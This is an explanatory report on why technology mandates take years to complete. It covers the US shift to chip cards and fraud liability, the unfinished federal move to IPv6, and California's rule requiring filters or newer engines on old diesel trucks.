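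A small cafe that takes $200,000 a year on cards and needs one $500 terminal would lose about $60 a year at the restaurant rate, so the terminal would take more than eight years to pay for itself. If terminals last five years, the owner saves money by not buying one.

An electronics shop with card sales of $2 million might have four terminals to replace, at a total cost of $2,000. The study has no category for electronics, but the department-store rate is a reasonable stand-in, because a Visa executive, Stephanie Ericksen, told American Banker that counterfeit fraud was occurring at "big retailers and electronics stores". At that rate the shop would lose about $5,100 a year and recover the cost of the terminals in five months. Even if it sold no more than the cafe and needed only one terminal, it would break even in about a year.

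These sums leave out staff time, software and the risk of one unusually large loss. They also treat r as fixed, but Ericksen says in PYMNTS's *Visa's Take On The EMV Chargeback Debate* that counterfeit fraud shifts from shops with chip readers to shops without them. The cafe's terminal would become worth buying if its losses rose from 3 cents to 5 cents per $100. A liability shift can therefore put more pressure on shops without chip readers as their neighbours comply, provided criminals find those shops.

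The pattern of early adoption broadly fits this reasoning. Hayashi and colleagues compared five kinds of business in the year to September 2016:

| Type of business | Fraud loss per $100 swiped | Share of in-person sales made by chip |
|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing | 25.4 cents | 32 percent |
| Grocery, food and drug | 12.6 cents | 46 percent |
| Travel | 9.0 cents | 18 percent |
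| Gas stations | 5.3 cents | 1 percent |
| Restaurants | 3.0 cents | 13 percent |

Businesses that lost more to fraud generally used chips more, although grocers used them more than department stores did, despite having half the loss rate. Gas stations, whose pumps had a later deadline, had hardly started using them. That is some evidence that the liability rule mattered, but pumps were also harder and more expensive to upgrade, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

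Not every shop that delayed had calculated whether switching to chip cards was worth the cost. A third of the small businesses in an Aite Group survey had never heard of the chip standard. Some shops also waited until after the Christmas season to avoid confusion at the checkout.

### Certification queues

Some shops bought terminals in time but still had to pay for fraud. Each installation had to pass certification tests before it could process chip payments, and the shop remained liable until the installation passed.

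A simple terminal took three or four weeks to certify. A full checkout system, which might combine software, hardware and payment processing from three companies, took four to six months. Medium-sized shops suffered most, according to Digital Transactions. The smallest shops usually had simple terminals, and Hayashi and colleagues suggest that processors may have given priority to their largest customers.

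Debit cards had been delayed even earlier. A federal rule requires every debit card to work on at least two unconnected networks, but Visa and MasterCard controlled the chip technology. They did not start agreeing to license the necessary part to rival debit networks for free until February 2014, about 20 months before the deadline.

The card networks offered shops relief in 2016. MasterCard cut 58 percent of its certification tests, according to The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants*. From July 2016 to April 2018, Visa stopped banks from charging shops for counterfeit purchases under $25. It expected this and a cap on chargebacks per card account to eliminate 40 percent of shops' counterfeit chargebacks by number, but only 15 percent by value. The relief was fair to shops waiting for certification, but it also removed most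 of the remaining pressure on cafes to accept chip cards, since few of their customers spend $25.

### The fuel pump postponements

The networks initially gave fuel pumps two extra years, until October 2017, because pumps were difficult and costly to upgrade. They then postponed that date to October 2020. When the pandemic damaged the economy, they postponed it again to April 2021, three and a half years after the original date for pumps.

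Gas stations' fraud losses on in-person sales rose from 1.3 cents per $100 before October 2015 to 5.3 cents in the year after, even though the liability rule for pumps hadn't changed. Hayashi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that criminals were working harder to exploit the magnetic stripe while they still could.

### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud initially fell, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud on its cards was 62 percent lower in early 2019 than in September 2015. Its better-known figure, a fall of 87 percent, covers only shops where chip transactions made up at least three-quarters of in-person spending. The 62 percent figure is the fairer measure because fraud moves away from such shops.

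Later evidence on debit cards is much less encouraging. Hayashi used Federal Reserve data to calculate counterfeit losses per $100 of in-person spending. On Visa, Mastercard and Discover's debit networks, the rate fell from 9.0 cents in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. On the networks that have traditionally used PINs, it fell from 3.2 cents in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. In Australia and France, the rate for credit and debit cards together was about 0.1 cents in 2021.

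The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because Visa's include credit cards and stop in March 2019, while Hayashi's cover only debit cards and run to 2021. Her figures also depend on an assumption about how the banks in the data split their payments between shops and the internet. She tentatively attributes the rise to criminals copying stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that chip terminals would fall back on reading the stripe.

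The rule moved fraud losses onto shops. Their losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose from 1.0 to 6.9 cents per $100 in the first year. In 2021 shops still bore more of the in-person fraud losses on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards than banks did.

### Did the fraud move online?

Fraud in online and other remote sales rose from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, more than offsetting the fall in shops. Growth in online shopping explains only part of this rise, because the rate of remote fraud on credit cards also rose, from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100.

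The longer record for debit cards shows no sudden jump in online fraud when the United States changed to chips. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, found that the online fraud rate on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose by 2.6 cents in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. She suggests that criminals had less reason to move online than in other countries, since they could still copy stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN. American companies also had better defences against online fraud by 2015 than other countries had when they changed to chips. Some fraud probably did move online, but the rate was already rising, and nobody has isolated the effect of chips.

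### Britain and other countries

The United Kingdom began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. France announced its national programme in 2003 and completed it by the end of 2006. Mexico started in 2006 and Canada in 2008.

Britain's cards came with PINs, which also protect against the use of stolen cards. According to a fraud-detection company's figures, cited by Alter and Neumann, British counterfeit fraud fell by 56 percent between 2005 and 2013. Online and other remote fraud rose by 79 percent between 2005 and 2008, then declined as shops improved their checks. This fits the standard account, in which fraud moves online, much better than the American debit data do.

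Ericksen said in 2015 that in countries that had shifted liability earlier, chips handled 60 to 70 percent of domestic payments two or three years after the shift, and about 90 percent a year or two after that. The United States took about four years to reach the first level and eight to reach the second. Hayashi and colleagues cite the lack of a government mandate as one difference, but the American debit rule, the certification queues and the large number of terminals would have slowed a mandate too.

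### The end of the magnetic stripe

A shop that adopts chips protects itself, but a thief can still use a copied stripe anywhere that accepts one. Removing the stripe from cards would close this gap and be the first hard cutoff in the transition.

In August 2021 Mastercard published a schedule for removing the magnetic stripe from its cards. Banks could leave the stripe off new cards from 2024 in most markets and from 2027 in the United States. From 2029 no new Mastercard credit or debit card would have a stripe, and by 2033 no cards with stripes would remain in use. The plan exempted prepaid cards in the United States and Canada. In 2022, Americans used chips less with prepaid cards than with any other kind of card.

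In mid-2026 EMVCo, which sets technical standards for chip cards, announced that one of its specifications for contactless terminals no longer supports a mode that imitates the stripe. It also reported that more than 97 percent of in-person card payments worldwide used chips in 2025. If Mastercard keeps to its schedule, its last striped credit and debit cards will disappear about 18 years after American shops became liable for fraud on cards they swiped.

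## Why is the move to IPv6 unfinished after two decades of mandates?

Adopting IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems, brings much less immediate benefit than installing a chip reader did, because a network can use IPv6 only to reach others that have adopted it too. A shop with a chip reader escaped most counterfeit losses at once, even if no other shop had one. The United States government ordered its agencies to move to IPv6 in 2005, 2010 and 2020, but neither they nor the rest of the internet have finished.

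### Two systems that cannot talk directly

Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination. IPv4, which dates from the early 1980s, uses 32-bit addresses, so it has about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6 uses 128-bit addresses, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38.

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, recounts in *How We Measure* (2025) that by 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and that one important class of addresses would have run out in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, delayed the shortage by letting networks take smaller blocks of addresses. In 1994 it also chose a long-term successor to IPv4, now called IPv6, which changed little except the length of the address.

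That change made the systems incompatible. An IPv4 machine has room for only a 32-bit address, so it can't put an IPv6 address on a packet, and it needs a translator to communicate with a machine that runs only IPv6. The engineers therefore expected the transition to take two steps. First, every machine and network would run both systems at once, which is called dual stack. Second, once all of them did so, everyone could turn IPv4 off.

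The plan was to complete the first step of the transition before IPv4 addresses ran out. The central pool of addresses ran out in early 2011, but in 2012 only 0.5 percent of users had IPv6. Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early 1990s nobody imagined the transition would take more than five years, and he now projects that it will take about fifty.

### The cost of moving first

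IPv6 is no faster or more secure than IPv4, as Huston explains in APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), so a provider can't charge customers more for it. The main saving is that traffic on IPv6 needs no IPv4 address. Suppose a provider would spend a dollars a year on IPv4 addresses and the equipment for sharing them if all its traffic used IPv4. Running IPv6 as well costs c dollars a year, and f is the share of traffic that can use IPv6 at both ends. Adding IPv6 then pays only if, roughly,

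$$a \times f > c$$

Suppose an internet provider would save $1 million if all its traffic could use IPv6, and adding IPv6 costs $300,000. The provider gains once more than 30 percent of its traffic can use IPv6. At 5 percent, it saves $50,000 and loses $250,000 overall. The provider has little control over this share, which also depends on websites and device makers, and they had no reason to add IPv6 while providers lacked it.

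An internet provider also cannot save money by closing its IPv4 network early. Even if 90 percent of websites had IPv6, its customers would still want to reach the rest, so it would have to keep IPv4 or pay for translation between the two protocols. In 2024, only 47 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites were reachable over IPv6.

Operating system makers moved first, adding IPv6 to Windows, Linux, Apple's systems and Android. This made matters worse for a time, because the networks around these computers didn't support IPv6, so the computers wrapped IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One automatic method of doing this failed on 20 to 30 percent of connections and another on about 40 percent, which damaged IPv6's reputation.

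### How sharing relieved the shortage

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public address. When a laptop sends a packet, the home router replaces the laptop's private address with the household's public one and adds a number, called a port, that identifies the connection. The reply comes back to the same port, and the router passes it to the laptop. The router has 65,536 port numbers and can reuse each one when a connection ends. Many providers run a second, larger translator that lets many households share the same address.

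Websites also share addresses. Browsers now send the site's name when they open an encrypted connection, so one server can host many sites at a single address. By late 2024, an estimated 20 billion devices were using the internet, but its routing tables contained only about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or one for about every seven devices.

NAT's great advantage over IPv6 is that a provider can install it without waiting for anyone else, but it breaks some applications. Engadget's *The internet needs IPv6 and so does your home network* describes a 2013 test of everyday applications behind providers' translators. Web browsing and Netflix worked, but direct Xbox connections failed when both players shared a public address.

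Companies can also buy IPv4 addresses from one another. Prices rose steeply in 2021, then fell to between $30 and $40 an address and stayed around that level in 2024. Huston takes the stable price as a sign that buyers no longer pay extra for scarcity. At that price, a provider that put ten customers behind each address would pay a one-time $3 to $4 per new customer.

Networks that adopt IPv6 help keep down the price of IPv4 addresses for those that have not. Most applications use IPv6 when both ends have it, so each network that adopts it needs fewer IPv4 addresses and leaves more for everyone else. This reduces the pressure on the remaining networks to switch, whereas the move to chip cards put more pressure on shops that had not adopted them, because fraud moved to those shops.

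### Three federal orders

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had supervised the government's year 2000 repairs, issued all three orders. The latest is memorandum M-21-07, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, by the office's director (Vought, 2020). It defines three levels of adoption. A product is IPv6-capable if it implements IPv6 correctly, IPv6-enabled if IPv6 is on for everyday use, and IPv6-only if IPv4 is no longer in use.

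| Order | What agencies had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Enable IPv6 on their backbone networks | June 2008 |
| September 2010 | Run public services, such as websites and email, on IPv6 | September 2012 |
| September 2010 | Do the same for internal programs that use public servers | September 2014 |
| November 2020 | Make 20 percent of networked assets IPv6-only | September 2023 |
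| November 2020 | Make 50 percent IPv6-only | September 2024 |
| November 2020 | Make 80 percent IPv6-only | September 2025 |

The 2020 memorandum sets no penalty for missing a date and provides no money. Its summary of the two earlier orders mentions neither.

The 2005 order covered only the backbone, the main lines that connect an agency's networks. An agency could meet it while its website, email and desktop computers stayed on IPv4. Vought credits the government's programme with encouraging companies to develop IPv6 products, but gives no figure for how many agencies met the 2008 deadline.

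A procurement rule followed in December 2009, requiring agencies to specify IPv6 when buying networked equipment unless their chief information officer granted a waiver. It was meant to upgrade existing equipment through ordinary replacement, without a separate budget. But such a rule can only ensure that equipment supports IPv6, and someone still has to turn it on.

**The 2010 order** was easier for outsiders to check, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested agencies' public domains every week. Four days before the 2012 deadline, 11 percent of 1,498 domains had working IPv6 and 54 percent showed no progress, according to CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline*. An undated article, Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support*, reports that only 10 of 1,565 domains passed NIST's tests for websites, email and domain name servers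 together. (Those servers look up the address that belongs to a name.)

Many U.S. federal agencies still had public websites without IPv6 in late 2017, according to CircleID's *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2018). In March 2020, NIST's tracker showed IPv6 work in progress on 350 services at the main agencies and no visible progress on another 64, according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020). The 2020 memorandum asked agencies that had missed the 2012 and 2014 deadlines to finish "as soon as possible".

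Not all US federal agencies have met the 2012 goal for adopting IPv6, which covered email. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main domain had IPv6 on its website and domain name servers, but on none of its four mail servers. By then, the goal was more than 13 years overdue.

The data company IPinfo looked up 13,338 American government domains for its undated report *The State of IPv6 Across US Government*. In a group made up mainly of federal domains, 27.1 percent had an IPv6 address, compared with 4.4 percent of military domains, although the Defense Department has had its own IPv6 mandate since 2003. Much of the progress came from Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for others and turns IPv6 on by default. Of all the government domains with IPv6, 70.8 percent used Cloudflare.

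The 2020 order moved to the second step of the original plan, dropping IPv4, while most of the internet was still on the first. OMB reasoned that running both protocols is complex, expensive and harder to secure. It exempted national security systems. It also accepted that public services might need to keep an IPv4 connection for outside users for some time, but noted that the systems behind that connection could still run on IPv6 alone.

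The clearest evidence of how agencies responded is an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS had missed the 20 percent IPv6-only target for September 2023. The IRS had instead prioritized making 85 percent of its assets dual stack by that December. That goal was sensible under the older orders, but dual-stack machines don't count towards an IPv6-only target.

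The IRS had also missed the deadline for testing an IPv6-only system by more than two years, and completed the test only after the auditors asked for evidence of it. Its equipment inventory was inaccurate, and contracting officers had not consistently checked 8 of 12 technology purchases for IPv6. Federal News Network reports that in June 2020 GAO found the Defense Department had no inventory of compliant equipment, no cost estimate and no risk analysis. An inventory was the first step of the year 2000 repairs, and without one an agency can't calculate what share of its machines comply.

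Some agencies set higher targets. The Energy Department advised all its sites, including the national laboratories, to aim for 100 percent by September 2025, according to a briefing by DeMar (2021). Results for the government as a whole are hard to find. OMB published quarterly counts during the year 2000 repairs but doesn't appear to have published any for the 2025 target.

A former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force writes in HSToday's *If Not Now, When?* that many agencies missed that target. No agency had announced reaching 80 percent as of October 2025, and the former co-chair infers that most fell well short, since a successful agency would probably have said so. The lack of announcements is weak evidence, but the IRS audit is consistent with that conclusion. The commentary attributes the shortfall to old systems, tight budgets, a lack of trained staff and the absence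 of consequences for missing a deadline. It also says that many "IPv6-capable" systems relied on security and monitoring tools designed around IPv4.

### How many people use IPv6

Google measures the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. That share briefly reached 50 percent for the first time on 28 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services*. It was just under 51 percent on 17 October 2026, up from about 33 percent on the same day in 2020. Google puts the share at 87 percent in France, 55 percent in the United States and just over 6 percent in China.

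APNIC's global estimate is lower, at 42 percent in April 2026. APNIC places 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day, each containing a short program that tries to fetch one item available only over IPv6. If the item arrives, the user has IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that advertisements reach some countries more than others, so APNIC weights each country's result by its number of internet users. For single countries the two sources generally agree, which suggests the weighting accounts for most of the gap.

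In a comment on that article, Jordi Palet argues that Google's figure is too low because Google can't measure China, and that the true share may be 65 to 75 percent. But APNIC includes China, weighted by its large online population, and still gets a lower figure than Google.

Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. At the Seattle exchange, where many networks hand traffic to one another, IPv6 was only about 10 percent of traffic. Palet partly explains the gap by noting that large companies keep copies of popular videos inside providers' own networks, so a video may cross an exchange once and then go to thousands of viewers. Exchanges therefore miss much of the traffic most likely to use IPv6.

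### Why mobile operators and India moved faster

4G equipment removed most of the cost of moving to IPv6 for mobile operators. Running IPv4 and IPv6 together on 3G was impractical because of how operators paid for the equipment. A design change in 4G let them run both at no extra cost, which brings c in the formula close to zero. The share of the world's users with IPv6 rose from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018.

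Established companies had already paid for their IPv4 networks and wanted to get the most out of them. The Indian mobile company Reliance Jio was a newcomer, and it planned to become the country's largest mobile operator at a time when new IPv4 addresses were scarce, so it built its network on IPv6 from the start. By October 2025, more than 77 percent of India's internet users had IPv6, according to APNIC. India's income per person is much lower than that of most countries with high adoption.

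Customers of such an operator don't have to do anything. Home broadband has moved to IPv6 quickly where the provider also controls the customer's router, according to PING, APNIC's podcast. Where each provider decides for itself, adoption varies widely even within a country. In the United States, about 85 percent of Comcast and AT&T users have IPv6, but fewer than 25 percent of Frontier's do. The overall US share hardly changed between mid-2019 and late 2024.

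China's pace is harder to judge. Reports from China claimed more than 700 million IPv6 users at the end of 2022, about half the population, but APNIC's *Four of the world's top 10 populous economies driving IPv6 adoption* (2023; also distributed by Publicnow, 2023) notes that neither APNIC's measurements nor other foreign ones confirmed this. Google's 6 percent figure isn't a reliable guide either, because most people in China can't use its services. The government has reportedly set a goal of 100 percent by 2030.

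### Does the transition need to finish?

In 2024 Huston extended the trend in IPv6 adoption since January 2020 in a straight line and projected that it would reach 100 percent in late 2045. He stressed that this assumes only that the future will resemble the recent past. Google's figures rose by about 3 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2026. At that rate they would reach 90 percent in about 2039. On a logistic curve, they would reach 90 percent in about 2044 and 99 percent in the 2060s.

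Huston doubts that the end date matters. The purpose of IPv6 was to give every device its own address, and by 2045 the internet would have worked for about thirty years without that. People now find services by name, and companies store copies of their content close to users, so neither a phone nor a website needs a permanent address of its own. If he is right, many networks have no pressing reason to finish the move.

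One reader replied that the internet is not working. The reader argued that shared addresses suit websites but make it hard for two people's devices to connect directly, which pushes users towards a few very large companies. Huston said that he partly shared this frustration, but that nobody is in charge of the internet and companies build what they think customers want.

APNIC's 2026 article argues that slow progress doesn't mean failure, because IPv6 required heavy investment and companies naturally moved at different times. It adds that staying on IPv4 isn't simple either, since modern IPv4 networks already depend on layers of translation. *IPv6 reaches a turning point*, from the Latin American registry LACNIC, goes further, arguing that a business offering only IPv4 now gives its customers slower and less reliable service. National adoption figures can also jump when a large provider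 switches, so a forecast that assumes smooth growth may be too pessimistic.

The share of users with IPv6 is still rising, so there is a strong case that the first step, giving users IPv6, is slow but on course. The case is much weaker for the second step, doing without IPv4. Huston would call the transition complete when a provider can run a viable service with no IPv4 at all, which depends on the slowest websites and companies as well as on users. No single body can switch off IPv4 the way broadcasters could switch off their analogue television transmitters. Each network decides for itself, and it loses little by waiting while IPv4 addresses are cheap and translation works.

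## How long does it take to clean up diesel engines already in use?

Compliance among heavy trucks registered in California passed 90 percent in 2020, about 12 years after the state adopted a rule requiring owners of old diesel trucks to fit filters or buy newer engines. From 2020, the state refused to register trucks that did not comply, a penalty with no equivalent in the federal IPv6 orders.

### Why old trucks needed their own rule

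In the United States, new heavy diesel trucks have generally come with a particulate filter since the 2007 engine model year. Most engines since 2010 also have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses a chemical reaction to break down nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. Neither change affected trucks already in use. The *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021) from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, says that manufacturers design diesel engines to last decades.

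Replacement has been slow nationwide. Fleet Maintenance's *New emissions rules take effect in California* gives an industry group's figures for January 2023, which imply that 53 to 70 percent of American diesel trucks used the newest generation of diesel technology. The estimate is a range because it is unclear whether the group's 53 percent refers to all commercial trucks or only to diesel ones.

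A retrofit puts a filter into an older truck's exhaust system. Exhaust gas passes through the filter's porous walls, which trap the soot. Heat burns off the soot but leaves some ash, which the owner has to have cleaned out. An evaluation by CARB (2020) found that filters remove more than 98 percent of toxic diesel particles and do not make truck fires more likely. Some fleets had trouble with their filters, mainly because of engine faults and poor maintenance.

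Retrofits are expensive. According to Berkeley Lab's *Study of Port of Oakland Truck Emissions Reported at Hearing*, public agencies gave $25 million towards more than 1,300 retrofits for trucks serving the port. That is about $19,000 of public money a truck, and the owners still had to pay part of the cost.

### The schedule and the recession

CARB adopted the Truck and Bus Regulation in December 2008. It applies to diesel trucks and buses over 14,000 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes) already in use in California, including those registered elsewhere. By 1 January 2023, nearly all of them needed a 2010 or newer engine, according to CARB (2022). The table, based on CARB's *Enforcement Data* and a CARB fact sheet, shows the schedule for vehicles over 26,000 pounds.

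| Engine model year | Filter required from January | 2010 or newer engine required from January |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | – | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | – | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | 2014, if not already fitted | 2023 |

The owner of a 1998 engine could therefore keep using it for eight more years by installing a filter. The oldest engines needed no filter, presumably because few owners would pay for one on a truck they would soon have to replace. Lighter trucks also needed no filter, but their owners had to replace the engines between 2015 and 2023.

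CARB had already loosened the rule when it set these dates. *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018), a California Court of Appeal decision, recounts that the recession had sharply reduced trucking by the time the rule took effect in January 2010. CARB responded by delaying the first compliance dates by a year and most engine replacements by at least two years. It also dropped the filter requirement for certain light trucks, and nobody sued over any of these changes.

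CARB's staff reported that by October 2013, most of the 260,000 California-registered trucks that had to comply already did. About 20,000 still needed a filter, and nearly 15,000 of those belonged to fleets of three trucks or fewer. These small fleets had to bring their first truck into compliance by January 2014, but they often had trouble borrowing the money.

CARB announced in November 2013 that, until July 2014, it would not penalise owners who were making a good-faith effort to comply, such as by ordering a filter. It then proposed giving small fleets one more year for their second truck and two more for their third. Trucks that worked only in areas with cleaner air would get up to four more years for final compliance. CARB adopted the changes in 2014, after lengthening the delay for second trucks.

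### Compliance before and after the registration block

At first, only trucks from model years 1996 to 1999 had to comply, and Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that 90 percent of them did. But Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015* reports that the compliance rate for heavy trucks fell from 85 percent to between 70 and 75 percent over two years. CARB attributed the decline partly to the phase-in. The rule covered more engines each January, so the rate could fall even if every compliant owner stayed compliant.

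In 2016 CARB found 88,000 non-compliant trucks registered in California and up to 287,000 registered elsewhere but operating in the state. The table combines figures from CARB's 2020 report and its *2021 Annual Enforcement Report* (2022).

| Year | Compliance, registered in California | Compliance, registered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66 percent | – |
| 2017 | 77 percent | 73 percent |
| 2019 | 88 percent | – |
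| 2020 | 98 percent | 88 percent |
| 2021 | 98 percent | 93 percent |

The figures for 2017, 2020 and 2021 cover only heavy trucks. At the end of 2020, 96 percent of the lighter trucks registered in California complied. All these rates measure compliance with the requirements in force at the time, so a truck with a filter and a 2005 engine still counted as compliant in 2021.

CARB began using registration records to find violators before the state made compliance checks automatic. FreightWaves' *California emissions law brings "catch me if you can" era* explains that CARB put a hold on a truck's registration if the owner did not answer a violation notice within 30 days. Over two years it issued more than 24,000 holds and brought 35,000 trucks into compliance. A 2017 law made compliance a condition of registration from January 2020, so the Department of Motor Vehicles could refuse to register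 a truck without waiting for CARB to investigate its owner.

Compliance rose by about 7 percentage points a year between 2016 and 2019, and by about 10 points in 2020. The automatic check probably caused much of the later rise, but some of the earlier gain may have come from owners preparing for it. The rates also don't show how many owners cleaned up their trucks and how many sold them outside California. Inspections also found that compliance rose, from 78 percent in 2017 to 96 percent in 2021.

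California cannot refuse to renew the registration of a truck registered in another state, so it has to catch non-compliant ones on the road or through the companies that hire them. Two PepsiCo subsidiaries hired 104 fleets with non-compliant trucks. In a settlement with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each agreed to pay a $24,375 penalty and spend another $73,125 on air filters for schools. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) thinks its compliance figures for out-of-state trucks are too low, because they count every truck in a fleet that operates in California, including trucks that never enter the state.

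Land Line's *Truck engines older than model year 2010 banned in California* reports that about 36,900 trucks registered in California, and up to 192,400 registered elsewhere, faced the final deadline in January 2023. Trucks that travel less than 1,000 miles a year in California can keep their old engines. In August 2026, CARB still described the rule as in force, with registration denied to noncompliant vehicles.

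### The truckers who had already paid

John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, a trucking company in Fresno, had spent money to comply on time. In May 2014 the company and the California Trucking Association sued CARB, arguing that the new relief favoured competitors who had waited.

A $20,000 filter used for eight years would add $2,500 a year to the cost of running a truck, before maintenance. A competitor allowed to delay installing one could charge customers that much less. Truckers told CARB that this was already happening, and that more delay could bankrupt some companies that had complied.

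CARB acknowledged that the relief could seem unfair to owners who had complied early, but said it had tried to limit the harm. For example, the changes let these owners use their existing filters for longer and extended credits that they could count towards other trucks in their fleets.

A trial court ruled for the truckers in 2016. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in January 2018 on narrower grounds and found three faults with how CARB had acted:

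- **CARB committed itself too early.** State law requires an agency to review the environmental effects of a project before approving it. The court held that CARB had in effect approved the relief in November 2013, when it promised not to enforce the existing deadlines against owners who planned to use the new ones.
- **The environmental review was inadequate.** CARB argued that emissions would keep falling and reach the same level by 2023. But its own data suggested that trucks would emit 21 more tons of nitrogen oxides a day in 2017 than under the existing rule. The court said that this evidence required a fuller review.
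- **CARB ignored competition within California.** It had argued that it only needed to compare the state's trucking industry with companies elsewhere. The court held that it also had to consider whether the relief helped some California companies at the expense of others.

Under the ruling, the 2014 changes were void, but CARB could have proposed relief for late compliers again after a proper review. Overdrive's *After losing legal appeal, CARB is voiding some compliance alternatives* lists the options that truckers lost, including an exemption for cattle trucks and a slower schedule for heavy cranes.

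The decision came nearly four years after Lawson sued, so many owners had probably already used much of the extra time. Owners who had complied early said they had lost business, but the court did not order compensation for it.

### A faster rule at the ports

California gave drayage trucks, which carry containers between ports, rail yards and warehouses, an earlier schedule than other trucks. From January 2010 it banned drayage trucks with pre-1994 engines and required filters on engines from 1994 to 2003. It extended the filter requirement to 2004 engines in 2012 and to 2005 and 2006 engines in 2013. In January 2014 it banned all remaining pre-2007 engines, including those with new filters.

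*Effects of Exhaust After-Treatment and Fleet Modernization on Port of Oakland* (Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter, 2016) reports that only 2 percent of the port's trucks had filters in 2008. The share reached 54 percent in 2011 and 99 percent in early 2013, just over three years after the first deadline. Under the statewide rule, compliance reached 90 percent more than eight years after the first filter deadline.

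The port had the advantages of far fewer trucks, a state register that listed them, and grants that paid for part of the work. But many of the retrofits were useful there for only four years. By 2015 the researchers saw no retrofitted trucks at Oakland, although the statewide rule allowed many of them to work elsewhere until 2020 or later.

### What came out of the exhaust

The researchers also tested whether the new equipment reduced pollution. They parked a van full of instruments on an overpass above a road to the port and sampled the exhaust of trucks passing below. A camera read each licence plate, which they matched to the register to find the engine's age and equipment. They analysed a plume only if they could attribute it to a single truck.

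A van on a bridge catches only part of a truck's exhaust, so the researchers compared the amount of each pollutant with the amount of carbon dioxide, after subtracting what was already in the air. This gives the pollution per kilogram of fuel:

$$E = \frac{\text{pollutant in plume}}{\text{carbon dioxide in plume}} \times \frac{44}{12} \times 0.87$$

Diesel is about 87 percent carbon by weight, and 12 grams of carbon produce 44 grams of carbon dioxide, so burning a kilogram of diesel produces about 3.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If a truck's exhaust plume contains 0.2 grams of black carbon, the main component of soot, for each kilogram of carbon dioxide, the truck emits about 0.64 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel.

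| Year | Trucks in nitrogen oxide sample | Share with filters | Share with SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| 2011 | 378 | 54 percent | 2 percent |
| 2013 | 1,005 | 99 percent | 9 percent |
| 2015 | 1,218 | 99 percent | 25 percent |

Between 2009 and 2015, average emissions per kilogram of fuel fell by 70 percent for nitrogen oxides and 73 percent for black carbon. Emissions of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful nitrogen oxide, doubled over the same period as more trucks used filters. Trucks with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emitted nearly seven times as much nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, as trucks without it.

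Nearly all the fall in black carbon came before 2013. Average emissions then rose 12 percent by 2015, but the margin of error was 35 percentage points, so they may not have risen at all. The evidence of failing filters is stronger for engines from 2007 to 2009. Their average black carbon emissions rose by half, from 0.26 to 0.39 grams per kilogram of fuel, while the median stayed close to 0.05. Most of these trucks were still clean, but a few had become much dirtier.

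In 2015, 6 percent of the port's trucks produced 65 percent of its black carbon. Nearly all of these trucks had manufacturer-installed filters, yet each emitted more than the average truck without a filter. *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks* found similar deterioration in engines of the same age at a road tunnel, where filters on these engines had reduced black carbon by only 65 to 70 percent compared with slightly older engines that had none. The reduction was more than 90 percent for engines from 2010 onwards.

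A truck could therefore comply with the rule even if its filter no longer worked. To fix this, CARB approved a programme of regular emissions tests, now called Clean Truck Check, in December 2021. It planned to start roadside monitoring in January 2023 and phase in the tests during 2024, at first twice a year. CARB's *Enforcement Data Portal* reports that in 2025 the agency resolved more than 7,000 cases under the programme for about $535,000 in penalties. That is roughly $76 a case, so the threat of losing registration probably matters more to most owners than the fine.

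Inside Climate News' *Pollution Controls Failed Within Years on Certain Heavy Duty Trucks, Study Finds* reports another proposal, which would hold manufacturers responsible for how well their equipment works in use. This would put pressure on the companies that design the filters, whereas roadside tests put pressure on the owners.

### Grants and daily charges

The federal government mostly relies on owners to volunteer to clean up their old engines. Under the Diesel Emissions Reduction Act of 2005, the EPA helps pay for retrofits and replacements. The programme has no deadline for the whole fleet, and owners who keep their old trucks break no rule by not applying. Grants can also make a mandate easier to meet, as they did at Oakland.

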